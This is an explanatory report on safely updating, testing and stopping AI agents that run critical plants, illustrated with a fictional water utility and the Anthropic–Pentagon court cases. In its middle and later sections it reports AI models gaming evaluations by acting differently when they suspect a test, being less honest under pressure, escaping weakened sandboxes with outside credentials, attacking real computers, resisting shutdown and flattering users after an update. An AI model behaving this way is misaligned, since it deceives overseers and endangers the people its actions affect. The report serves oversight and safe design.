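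If the fictional water utility's agent had used Fable 5, the shift supervisor could have lost the model before seven on Friday evening, when the integrator's office was probably closed. The agent could have switched to an older Claude model, since those stayed available. But changing models is itself an update, and nobody would have tested the older model on that plant's chlorine dosing. The simple controller would have been the safer choice if it still worked and the staff remembered how to supervise it.

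Foreign utilities are more exposed because better identity checks would not protect them. K-water, the Korean water company, plans to work with OpenAI, and a similar order covering OpenAI's models could cut off every Korean plant that used them. An exemption for operators of critical infrastructure might help, but the 26 June exemption at first restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations.

### The Pentagon's fear of a remote switch

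One part of the US government was relying on Anthropic's ability to cut off its customers while another was arguing in court that this ability made the company dangerous. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

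On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

In a March filing, the government argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if the company felt that someone was crossing its "red lines", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. The Pentagon also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that use, and the government identified no attempt to stop it.

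Anthropic answered that it could not do what the government feared. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out evidence that the government did not rebut:

- Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and after deployment cannot access, alter or shut it down.
- It cannot see what military users ask the model.
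- The model does not change on its own. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one completely.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it for use.
- The restrictions on warfare and surveillance exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

Ordinary commercial customers, by contrast, use a version of Claude with safeguards that can intervene during use. In 2025 that version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, and nothing in the court's record suggests malice. But a public body had lost part of a service because of a rule the vendor had set for everyone. A water utility that asks about toxic chemicals could easily have the same problem.

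The government's argument changed during the case. On 17 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, declared that the company was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" replacement, and said that real-time access to the deployed model was not the government's true concern.

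### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also held that the law in question concerns adversaries who sabotage systems covertly, which doesn't describe a company that argues openly about its contract. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She noted that many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

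Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system. This is a reasonable concern for any operator, but an operator can also avoid the uncertainty by choosing another vendor, which Lin stressed the Pentagon was free to do.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the government in the other case, which depended on a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product under that law without any bad motive. The majority answered Anthropic's point about the missing kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time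 it trains a new model, and that the Pentagon could not keep using AI systems "trapped in amber".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion and deception, which would exclude a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that the next vendor would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,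 expects the full court to agree. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the August ruling too.

The two courts disagree less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin found that Anthropic has no switch in the Pentagon's systems, and the appeals court did not rely on one. It found a risk in the company's control over the next version, which Lin thought was common to many suppliers. Both points seem right. A vendor can't reach into a static model, but it can decide what the next model will do, and an operator that needs the new model has to accept those decisions or find another vendor.

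The Pentagon also gave itself time to change vendors. Its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Hegseth had said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, to allow a "seamless transition". Fable 5's customers had a few hours at best. An operator that chooses to stop using a model can plan the change around its work, but it has no chance to do so when the order goes to the vendor.

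### Hosted models and static models

A vendor can easily repair or withdraw a model it hosts. It can't easily cut off a static model on the operator's own machines, but that model keeps its faults until someone replaces it. The Pentagon's copies of Claude mostly fit the second description. Some may run on a cloud company's servers, but Anthropic can't reach them.

| | Hosted model | Static on-premises model |
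|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal by the vendor | Can take effect within minutes | Not possible remotely, unless the software contains a lock or must renew a licence |
| Withdrawal by a government | An order to the vendor can stop every customer | The government has to order each operator to stop |
| Repair of a known fault | The vendor can repair it for everyone at once | The operator has to obtain, test and install a new version |
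| Change without the operator's consent | Possible, unless the vendor offers and honours version pinning | Not possible unless someone else can install software |
| Detection of misuse | The vendor can monitor use and compare many customers | The operator has to detect it |

The new classifier for Fable 5 shows the advantage of hosting. Anthropic could give it to all its customers without any of them having to install anything. If 2,000 waterworks had each run their own copy of Fable 5, each would have had to arrange the repair. Some would still have been running the old version months later, as thousands of Tesla owners were after the Autopilot recall.

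Version pinning does not protect against withdrawal, because a pinned copy of Fable 5 would have disappeared on 12 June with the rest. A contract promising six months' notice would also have helped little, because the vendor has to obey the government even if that breaks its promise to a customer.

Running a static model doesn't remove the need to trust the vendor. If the researchers' account of the Newag trains is correct, a manufacturer can build a software lock into a product before delivery and never access the product again. A model could in principle contain a similar hidden condition. It would be harder to find, because nobody can yet read a large model's weights the way the researchers read the train's software and recognised a set of coordinates. The Pentagon's tests before deployment would catch the behaviour only if a tester happened to trigger it.

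The water utility's choice depends mainly on whether the simple controller can run the plant safely for three weeks without the model. If it can, the utility can accept a hosted model and benefit from quick repairs. Otherwise, the utility should keep a static model it has already tested at the plant, even an older and weaker one, or leave the agent out of any essential task.

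## How does updating an AI agent differ from updating a car?

A carmaker can list the software that determines how a car steers, and an inspector can check that list against the car. Nobody can make an equally complete list for an AI agent built on a hosted model, because its behaviour also depends on weights only the model vendor can see, notes it has saved and documents other people write. Any of these can change without the operator receiving an update, so a version number identifies an agent much less precisely than it identifies steering software.

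### Changes without an update

The hatchback maker in the earlier example sent the same steering update to 200,000 cars and gave it a new RXSWIN, the identifier for type-approved software. Any two of those cars with the same hardware should steer alike both now and a year from now.

Suppose, by contrast, that the water utility installs nothing on its agent throughout May:

- On 4 May the model vendor adjusts a filter. Some of the agent's questions about toxic algae now go to an older model.
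- On 11 May the agent saves a note that one of the cloudiness sensors reads high after cleaning. It now discounts that sensor, even on days when the water really is cloudy.
- On 18 May the weather service that the agent consults switches from hourly to daily rainfall totals. The numbers jump, and the agent prepares for a storm that isn't coming.
- On 25 May a contractor files a maintenance report advising staff to keep the dose at the minimum. The contractor meant a different tank, but the agent reads the report too.

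By June the agent responds differently to the same river water, though the plant's computer still shows the same version. Bad rainfall figures could mislead either an LLM agent or a conventional controller, but only the agent can read the contractor's report, and it may treat any sentence it reads as an instruction.

The vehicle rules make the carmaker responsible for its suppliers' code, an approach that would be harder to apply to AI agents. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that companies that adapt someone else's model can unintentionally weaken its safety features, and may know too little about the model to notice. The model's developer can't foresee every adaptation. If the law made the integrator responsible for the whole agent, the integrator would have to vouch for a model it can't inspect. Carmakers can usually demand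 test results from the firm that makes their steering computers, but a small integrator has much less leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What a model's name covers

One name can cover several models. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards diverted requests to the older Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. A customer who moved from 5.1 to 5.2 therefore got both a new model and a new rule for when a different model would answer. Waterworks deal with bacteria and toxic chemicals every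 day, so some of their questions could plausibly be either blocked or allowed under that rule.

One model can also have several names. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Vendors can change a product without renaming it. Anthropic replaced the initial version of one of its safeguards within two days of launching Fable 5, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name.

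An agent's name is even less informative if the agent learns on the job. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) observe in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* that medical AI systems that learn this way change over time and also become different from one another. If two hospitals install identical copies, the copies may give different answers about the same scan after a year of learning from different patients. A regulator might then have to monitor each copy. The copies could stay identical by pooling what they learn, but a system fitted to every hospital's patients may suit one hospital's patients less well. If 2,000 waterworks started with the same agent and each copy kept its own notes, the same problem would arise even if nobody retrained the model.

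The utility can recover some of this lost information by recording each part of the agent separately: hashes of the code and the standing instructions, a list of permissions, a dated copy of the memory, and the model name that the vendor reports. It can't hash the hosted model's weights, but it could ask the model the same test questions every day and look for changes in the answers. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, tried 24 such questions on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, and got identical answers from both. A longer test might tell them apart, but successive versions from one vendor are probably even more alike.

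### Better, worse or both

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company saw that something was wrong by Sunday 27 April, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

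OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes each looked beneficial alone but did harm together. Developers train these models partly by scoring their responses and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes rate a response highly because it agrees with them. The combined changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

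The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The user trial was a staged rollout, and it missed the sycophancy because the early users enjoyed it. Similarly, if a new version of a waterworks agent saves money by dosing a little less chlorine, the first 20 utilities to run it might report that they're delighted.

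A change in an AI's judgement is much harder to notice than the crashes that CrowdStrike's file caused. OpenAI took about two days to notice such a change after an update, even with hundreds of millions of users. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

New versions can also be much safer than old ones. In November 2026 Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model during tests. Pogorelec reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. An operator that had refused every update since June would still have been running Mythos 5, which did this more than 12 times as often in this test. The weakened sandbox gave the models unusual opportunities, so neither figure estimates how often they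 would do this in a real plant.

The version in between, Mythos 5.1, improved in one respect and got worse in another. Anthropic re-created an incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real computers during a security test. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 31 to 33 per cent of the re-created runs, down from 82 per cent. But Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to follow some standing instructions to assert things it knew to be false. That decline would matter a great deal to a utility whose agent writes the overnight log, and the utility could easily miss it in a single overall safety score.

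Small changes, such as in how an agent formats its answers, can matter as much as changes in its judgement. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code. Those models are obsolete, but an agent is still vulnerable to this kind of fault. The plant's ordinary software has to turn each answer into a pump command, and it may reject or misread a correct dose in an unfamiliar format.

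### How much a passed test proves

Suppose the utility runs a new version through 1,000 simulated situations and it makes no dangerous mistakes. A standard statistical rule divides three by the number of clean tests, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of dangerous mistakes is below 0.3 per cent. An agent that sets the dose every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so a version that passed every test could still make as many as 315 dangerous decisions a year, which would take effect unless something outside the model caught them.

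Even that limited assurance holds only if the model behaves in the plant as it did in the test. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Training may have taught a model to act carefully in situations that look like tests, much as some drivers slow down only for speed cameras.

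If the new version showed signs of suspicion in 900 of the 1,000 situations, the utility might reasonably count only the other 100 as evidence of its ordinary behaviour. The same rule then gives a limit of 3 per cent, or about 3,150 decisions a year. That limit could be too high, because a suspicious model may behave exactly as it would anyway, or too low, because a model may be suspicious without saying so.

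Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, and a water utility has an advantage over most AI companies in doing so. It can build tests from its years of real sensor readings, including their gaps and oddities. It can also run the new version beside the old one on live readings without connecting the new version's commands to the pumps, which engineers call shadow mode. A model would find it harder to tell either kind of test from normal work.

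A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' computers without permission. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and connected them to the open internet. Security Affairs reports a related case in which a research model at first treated the internet as simulated, then recognised a real company's name and left that target alone. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of that severity, so they seem to be rare. Still, a utility that runs emergency drills should probably never tell the live agent that the pumps it controls are simulated.

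### Pinned models and retirement dates

Version pinning would have protected the utility from Saturday night's replacement. Vendors that offer it typically give each fixed version its own name, often including a date, along with a general name that automatically switches to newer versions. An integrator that uses the general name has agreed, perhaps without thinking about it, to let the vendor decide when the plant changes models.

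Pinning the model doesn't freeze the whole agent, because the vendor can still adjust the filters around the model, and the agent's memory and the material it reads keep changing. The protection also ends when the vendor retires the model. Vendors retire old models because each one ties up expensive computers and often has weaknesses that newer ones lack. In its 2025 developer documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In April of that year, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would remove a preview version of GPT-4.5.

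These periods may suit a company that sells a chatbot, but a large pump can last 20 years. If a vendor keeps each model available for 18 months, the plant will use about 13 models over the life of one pump, and the utility can't refuse any of the replacements. A car usually still drives if its owner ignores the carmaker's updates, but a hosted model stops working once the vendor retires it.

Sixty days is also too short to see how a new model handles a river's seasonal changes. Snowmelt, summer algae and autumn leaves all change the water, and a utility that gets a new model in January will see it handle none of these before the old one becomes unavailable in March. The utility can test the new model on last year's readings, but those readings won't change in response to the model's choices, so they can't show what a lower dose would have done downstream.

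A utility could ask for a year's overlap between old and new models. One town has little bargaining power, but a group of 200 utilities might do better. A utility could instead avoid retirement dates by running a static model on its own machines.

### Plans that regulators approve in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with AI that reads scans. These models get worse as hospitals buy new scanners and their patients change, but until recently an improved version often needed a new approval, so a process meant to keep patients safe was leaving them with outdated software. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 2 per cent of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reported an update with new data.

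In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans. A device manufacturer submits a plan with its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again. It might retrain the model on new scans, make it work with another scanner, or in some cases extend it to another group of patients. A change that creates new risks or gives the device a different purpose still needs a separate review. The EU's AI Act also allows for planned changes by excluding them from its definition of "substantial modification".

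González and colleagues argue that manufacturers should settle several questions before approval, including which measurements count, how large a change must be to matter, and what to do when a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. Mythos 5.1 shows why that last question needs an early answer. A vendor that has spent months on a new model will be tempted to decide that the measurements that improved are the important ones.

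Monitoring is a weak point. Hatherley and Sparrow relay the criticism that an earlier FDA proposal gave little indication of how anyone would check performance after approval, and suggested that manufacturers might do it themselves. AI agents add another difficulty, because an integrator can't describe in its plan what the model vendor will change next year. The plan would instead have to specify the tests that any new model must pass.

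American nuclear power plants use a different method, under a federal rule known as 10 CFR 50.59. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers considered. The plant's operator may change equipment or procedures that the report describes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unless the change alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. In the version that the NRC adopted in 1999, the operator needs prior approval if the change would:

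- increase, by more than a minimal amount, the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or an important equipment failure that the report already covers (four criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or an equipment failure with a new kind of result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material;
- depart from the methods the report used to show that the plant is safe.

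The operator keeps written records of its reasoning and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. Inspectors can then look for changes that the operator should have submitted to the NRC first.

Under UN Regulation 156, the carmaker decides which of its own updates need approval. The nuclear rule gives this job to the organisation that runs the plant. Giving it to the operator has obvious appeal for waterworks, because the utility knows the site and bears the consequences. But nuclear operators employ teams of engineers to write the evaluations this requires, and a mid-sized town's water utility might have one person who could attempt one.

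The nuclear rule has already been hard to apply to software. One programming error can disable several backup systems at once, so plant engineers struggled to show that new digital controls couldn't produce a new kind of failure. The NRC published clearer guidance in 2018. The rule would be even harder to apply to an LLM, because nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong. On a strict reading, almost every new model would need prior approval.

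There is a way around this, because the criteria cover both the likelihood of a failure and its results. If a separate controller holds the chlorine dose between fixed limits, the worst possible dose is the same under the new model as under the old one. The utility would still have to compare how often each model gets the dose wrong, but it wouldn't need to predict every strange thing the new one might do. Firm limits outside the model would therefore make the agent easier to update as well as safer to run.

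### An identity for agents that keep learning

Qin and colleagues extend this reasoning to embodied agents, such as robots, that keep learning new skills after delivery. A hash of such an agent's weights is out of date after the first change, so they propose identifying the agent by its permissions.

In one proposed scheme, the operator starts with a document stating what the agent is for, what it must never do, which skills and equipment it may use, who may update it and how others can audit it. The hash of that document becomes the agent's identity. The agent can learn freely and become more capable indefinitely within those terms, and a signed log records what changes. Anything that would widen the terms, such as a new permission, needs the operator's signature and produces a new hash. Moving to a different model supplier also needs a signature.

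A separate program enforces the terms by checking every action before it happens. In a software test, the researchers made 32 attempts to get forbidden actions past several versions of this program. A version that checked only the names of actions let 75 per cent through. Two better versions let through 50 and 25 per cent, and one that traced what each action touched stopped them all.

That is a good result, but the test was small and the researchers ran it on their own system. The result also depends on the checking program correctly judging the effects of each action, which no program can do for every possible action. A waterworks may be one of the easier places to try this approach, because the agent needs only a few kinds of command, each with a number attached. The researchers know of no demonstration that follows one agent through its whole working life. They also warn that an operator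 who has to sign too often will stop reading what it signs, as the Jeep owners presumably did.

The scheme limits what an agent may do but doesn't ensure that the agent does it well. A chlorine dose can lie within the permitted range and still be too low for that day's water. If a vendor quietly replaces a hosted model, the agent's identity stays the same because the document hasn't changed. Qin and colleagues require the operator to sign for a change of supplier, but they accept that outsiders can't yet reliably verify which model is answering.

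### A change plan for the water utility

The utility could combine these ideas in a short plan and agree on it with its regulator before the agent starts work. The numbers below are examples, and a real utility would set them from its own records.

| Change | Test before use | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Repair to the plant computer's code, with the same commands and limits | One day on a spare computer, or two hours if urgent | Duty engineer |
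| New wording in the standing instructions | Replay of the past year's readings | Treatment manager |
| New model or changed filters | Replay, then 30 days in shadow mode | Treatment manager, who informs the regulator |
| New permission, wider dose limits or less human confirmation | Replay, shadow mode and a new risk assessment | Regulator |

The new version passes the replay if it meets three conditions. It never requests a dose outside the fixed limits. At least 99 per cent of its doses fall within 5 per cent of what the treatment staff consider right. It does no worse than the current version on any type of incoming water, because a good average could hide bad results after storms.

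Staff watch the plant around the clock for the first week after the change. If the chlorine level leaves its normal band twice in one day, the simple controller takes over, and the previous version is restored once the treatment manager agrees. The contract therefore has to guarantee that version stays available for at least a month after the change.

The plant's computer copies the agent's memory notes every week. The treatment manager reads the new notes and deletes any that the readings don't support.

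**Records.** The utility logs each part of the agent after every change and sends the regulator a summary once a year.

If the replay takes two weeks, testing a new model takes about 44 days, which leaves 16 days of a 60-day retirement notice. That is too short to repeat the testing if the model fails, or to fit in the month of overlap after the switch. The utility needs a longer notice period in its contract, or it has to be willing to run on the simple controller until a new model passes.

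Under this plan, the replacement on Saturday night would have counted as an unapproved change. If the vendor had reported a new model name, the plant's computer could have detected the change and switched to the simple controller before the new model set any doses. If the vendor had kept the old name, the first sign of trouble might still have been the chlorine readings on Sunday morning.

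## Can an AI agent running a plant be stopped safely?

A plant can stop its AI agent safely if something else is ready to take over and stopping the agent doesn't depend on the agent itself. Suppose chlorine readings fall at a water utility and the shift supervisor cuts off the agent with one switch. The water still needs chlorine, the agent may have commands in a queue, and its program may try to reconnect.

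### Why stopping gets harder

Perez compares stopping an agent with stopping an escalator, a chemical plant and a railway. The escalator is the simplest case because anyone can see that a rider is in trouble, anyone may press the red button, and people can still walk on a stopped escalator. But someone has to press the button. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the button. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

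A chemical reactor can become more dangerous when part of it stops. Some reactions give off heat, which stirring and cooling water must constantly carry away. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that losing either can start a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and so produces more heat. Trained staff therefore shut such a plant down in a fixed order.

On a railway, stopping one train can put it in the path of the next. In 1898 London's Metropolitan Railway told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail to warn the following driver. On modern trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

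A stopped train can also be unsafe. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and applied too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and 47 people died.

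To stop a faulty AI agent at a waterworks safely, someone has to notice the fault and act, and chlorine dosing has to continue. By then, the agent's commands may already have reached other equipment. The utility, the integrator and the model vendor each control only part of the system. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the shutdown mechanism must work without the agent's cooperation.

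### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets them out for the company's robot arms:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

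An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarises the 2006 edition of the emergency-stop standard, since replaced. Category 0 cuts power immediately, so a spinning saw might coast to a halt, while category 1 can use the motor to brake the blade before power is cut. The stop command overrides the machine's other functions and stays in force until someone resets it by hand where it was given. Resetting it allows the machine to be restarted but doesn't restart it.

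None of the three stop categories quite fits a waterworks, because each ends with the machine at rest. If the agent and the pumps are treated as separate machines, the agent can have something like a category 0 stop. It loses control of the pumps immediately, with no chance to finish its task, while another controller keeps them running.

The HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which has to keep working for the plant to stay safe. Active protection depends on supplies that can fail. The utility's simple controller needs electricity, a working flow meter and chlorine in the tank, so the plan for stopping the agent has to cover those too.

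### A separate safety system

Chemical plants normally have two sets of controls. One runs the process from minute to minute. The other is a safety system, which monitors a few critical measurements and acts if any crosses a limit, for example by closing a valve. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group for safety-related control systems, explains that plants keep the two systems separate to reduce the chance that one fault disables both.

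The HSE expects protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the controls. If the two share sensors, power, wiring or maintenance staff, the plant's operator has to consider how a problem with any of these could make both fail. The HSE also prefers simple protective systems to complex ones.

The value of independence is easy to calculate for the agent that passed all its tests but could still make 315 dangerous decisions a year. Suppose the utility puts a dose limiter between the agent and the pumps. This simple device blocks any dose outside fixed limits for the current flow. The table compares using the limiter with relying on staff to respond to an alarm. The failure rates for staff come from the HSE, and the rate for the limiter is illustrative.

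| Protection | Share of dangerous decisions that get through | Dangerous doses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff responding to alarms, typical | 1 in 10 | 32 |
| Staff responding to alarms, best case | 1 in 100 | 3 |
| Independent dose limiter | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 |
| The same limiter, sharing a faulty flow meter with the agent | About 1 in 10 | 32 |

In the last row, a tenth of the agent's dangerous decisions come from false readings on the flow meter. The limiter gets the same false readings, so it lets those doses through. Sharing the meter makes the limiter no better than a typical member of staff, even though the limiter itself works perfectly well. A second flow meter would probably improve safety more than a better limiter.

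The limiter also shouldn't have to act often. The HSE treats a protective system that has to act more than once a year as a high-demand system and measures its reliability more strictly. If the limiter blocks the agent every day, the utility is using its emergency protection as an ordinary control and should probably remove the agent.

The limiter's software and passwords have to be independent too. In 2017, malicious software later named Triton accidentally shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant, and investigators found it only because of that shutdown. Its makers designed it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. If the agent, or anyone using the integrator's remote login, can change the limiter's settings, the limiter isn't independent, even in its own locked cabinet.

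### Six places to stop an agent

The limiter makes a bad agent less dangerous, but somebody still has to stop it. The program that turns an LLM's answers into pump commands needs passwords and digital keys to reach the equipment. If the program loses that access, Perez points out, a model that doesn't stop when told to can achieve nothing. Stopping an agent is therefore much more like ordinary computer security than like getting it to obey.

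Perez identifies six sites at which someone could interrupt an agent:

| Site | Who usually controls it | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Model vendor | New answers | Commands the program already has |
| Tool interfaces, which connect the program to equipment and services | Operator | Use of a particular tool | The program, which may retry or find another tool |
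| The program's server | Operator or cloud company | That copy of the program | The model, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model vendor | Replies to the program | The program and the commands it has sent |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | Access to processors | Processors already in use, if the only control is on buying new ones |
| Power | Electricity company or data centre | Equipment at one location | Equipment and effects elsewhere |

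Stopping the agent at any site doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has ordered the wrong chemical or closed a valve, someone has to cancel the order or reopen the valve. The list is also incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately during a test communicated through a shared store of software components. Cutting off that store would have been another way to interrupt them.

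The tool interface is the best place for the water utility to start. The limiter already sits there, so the utility can add a switch that blocks all the agent's commands without a vendor's help. Stopping a hosted model through its chips or power supply is much less practical, because the same equipment serves many other customers. The model vendor can cut off replies, as Anthropic did in June, but it does so without knowing the condition of each plant.

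If the model stops sending commands, the program might leave the last dose in place for hours, so the limiter needs a timer. If the agent normally sets the dose every five minutes, the limiter could switch to the simple controller after ten minutes without a valid command. Under a similar Metropolitan Railway rule in 1898, a driver who ran over a warning charge and then saw no signal had to treat the missing signal as a danger signal.

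### A stop sequence for the water utility

Suppose the supervisor finds at six on Sunday morning that the water leaving the plant has too little chlorine, and she presses a button on the panel. The equipment can carry out the first three steps automatically within a minute, and staff do the rest.

1. Freeze new commands. The limiter blocks everything the agent sends to the pumps and valves. It also clears the queue, including any valve movements the agent has scheduled for later.
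2. Hold safe setpoints. The pumps switch to speeds and doses that the treatment staff chose in advance for the season. Holding the agent's last settings would preserve the low dose that caused the alarm.
3. Hand over to the fallback. The simple controller begins to adjust the dose in proportion to flow. Fixed settings are safe only for a short time, because the flow rises when the town wakes up.
4. Revoke credentials. Staff cancel the agent's passwords and keys, including those for the maintenance system and the chemical supplier, so that a restarted copy of the program can't reconnect. They do this after the handover in case the fallback turns out to use one of the same accounts.
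5. Preserve logs. Staff copy the agent's instructions, memory and commands, along with the sensor readings, before anyone restarts or unplugs the plant's computer. They ask the integrator and the model vendor to keep their records too.
6. Confirm. Staff check the pumps and valves at the equipment itself and test the chlorine by hand, because a screen that gets its data from the agent's program may be wrong. They also tell the supervisor that the stop has worked.
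7. Set conditions for restart. The treatment manager writes down what has to happen before the agent gets any control back.

It is easy to forget to tell the supervisor that the stop button has worked. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked, but nobody had told them. A supervisor who sees no sign that the stop button worked might similarly start switching off pumps.

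The sequence also doesn't deal with the water that left the plant overnight. The utility has to work out where it went, test it, and decide whether to flush the pipes or warn customers, and a fast stop reduces this work without eliminating it.

The agent shouldn't restart just because someone has reset the button. The HSE likewise says that automatic safety shutdowns should not reset themselves without a good reason. The utility might require that staff have found the cause, the repaired version has passed the tests in the change plan, and the agent has new credentials. The agent could regain control of the pumps first and the chlorine a week later.

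Aviation regulators use conditions like these. After two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the work each aircraft needed before flying again. This may be harder for the utility to copy, because investigators can often trace a fault in conventional software but may never learn why an LLM chose a low dose. If they don't, a good test result is weaker evidence that the fault is gone, and the utility should probably give the agent fewer permissions than it had before.

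### Who sent the stop command?

The utility has to check who sent a stop command, because an attacker could use a false one to disrupt the plant. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrative control after a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. An attacker who could impersonate the integrator might stop the agents at 2,000 waterworks during a storm.

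The equipment has to check both who sent a stop command and whether that sender may order that particular stop. The integrator might have the right to suspend its own program but not to turn off a pump. Each remote command should carry a digital signature and a number that is never used twice, so that an attacker can't record a genuine command and send it again. Perez argues that these checks should work independently of the agent, which shouldn't be able to decide whether a valid command applies to it.

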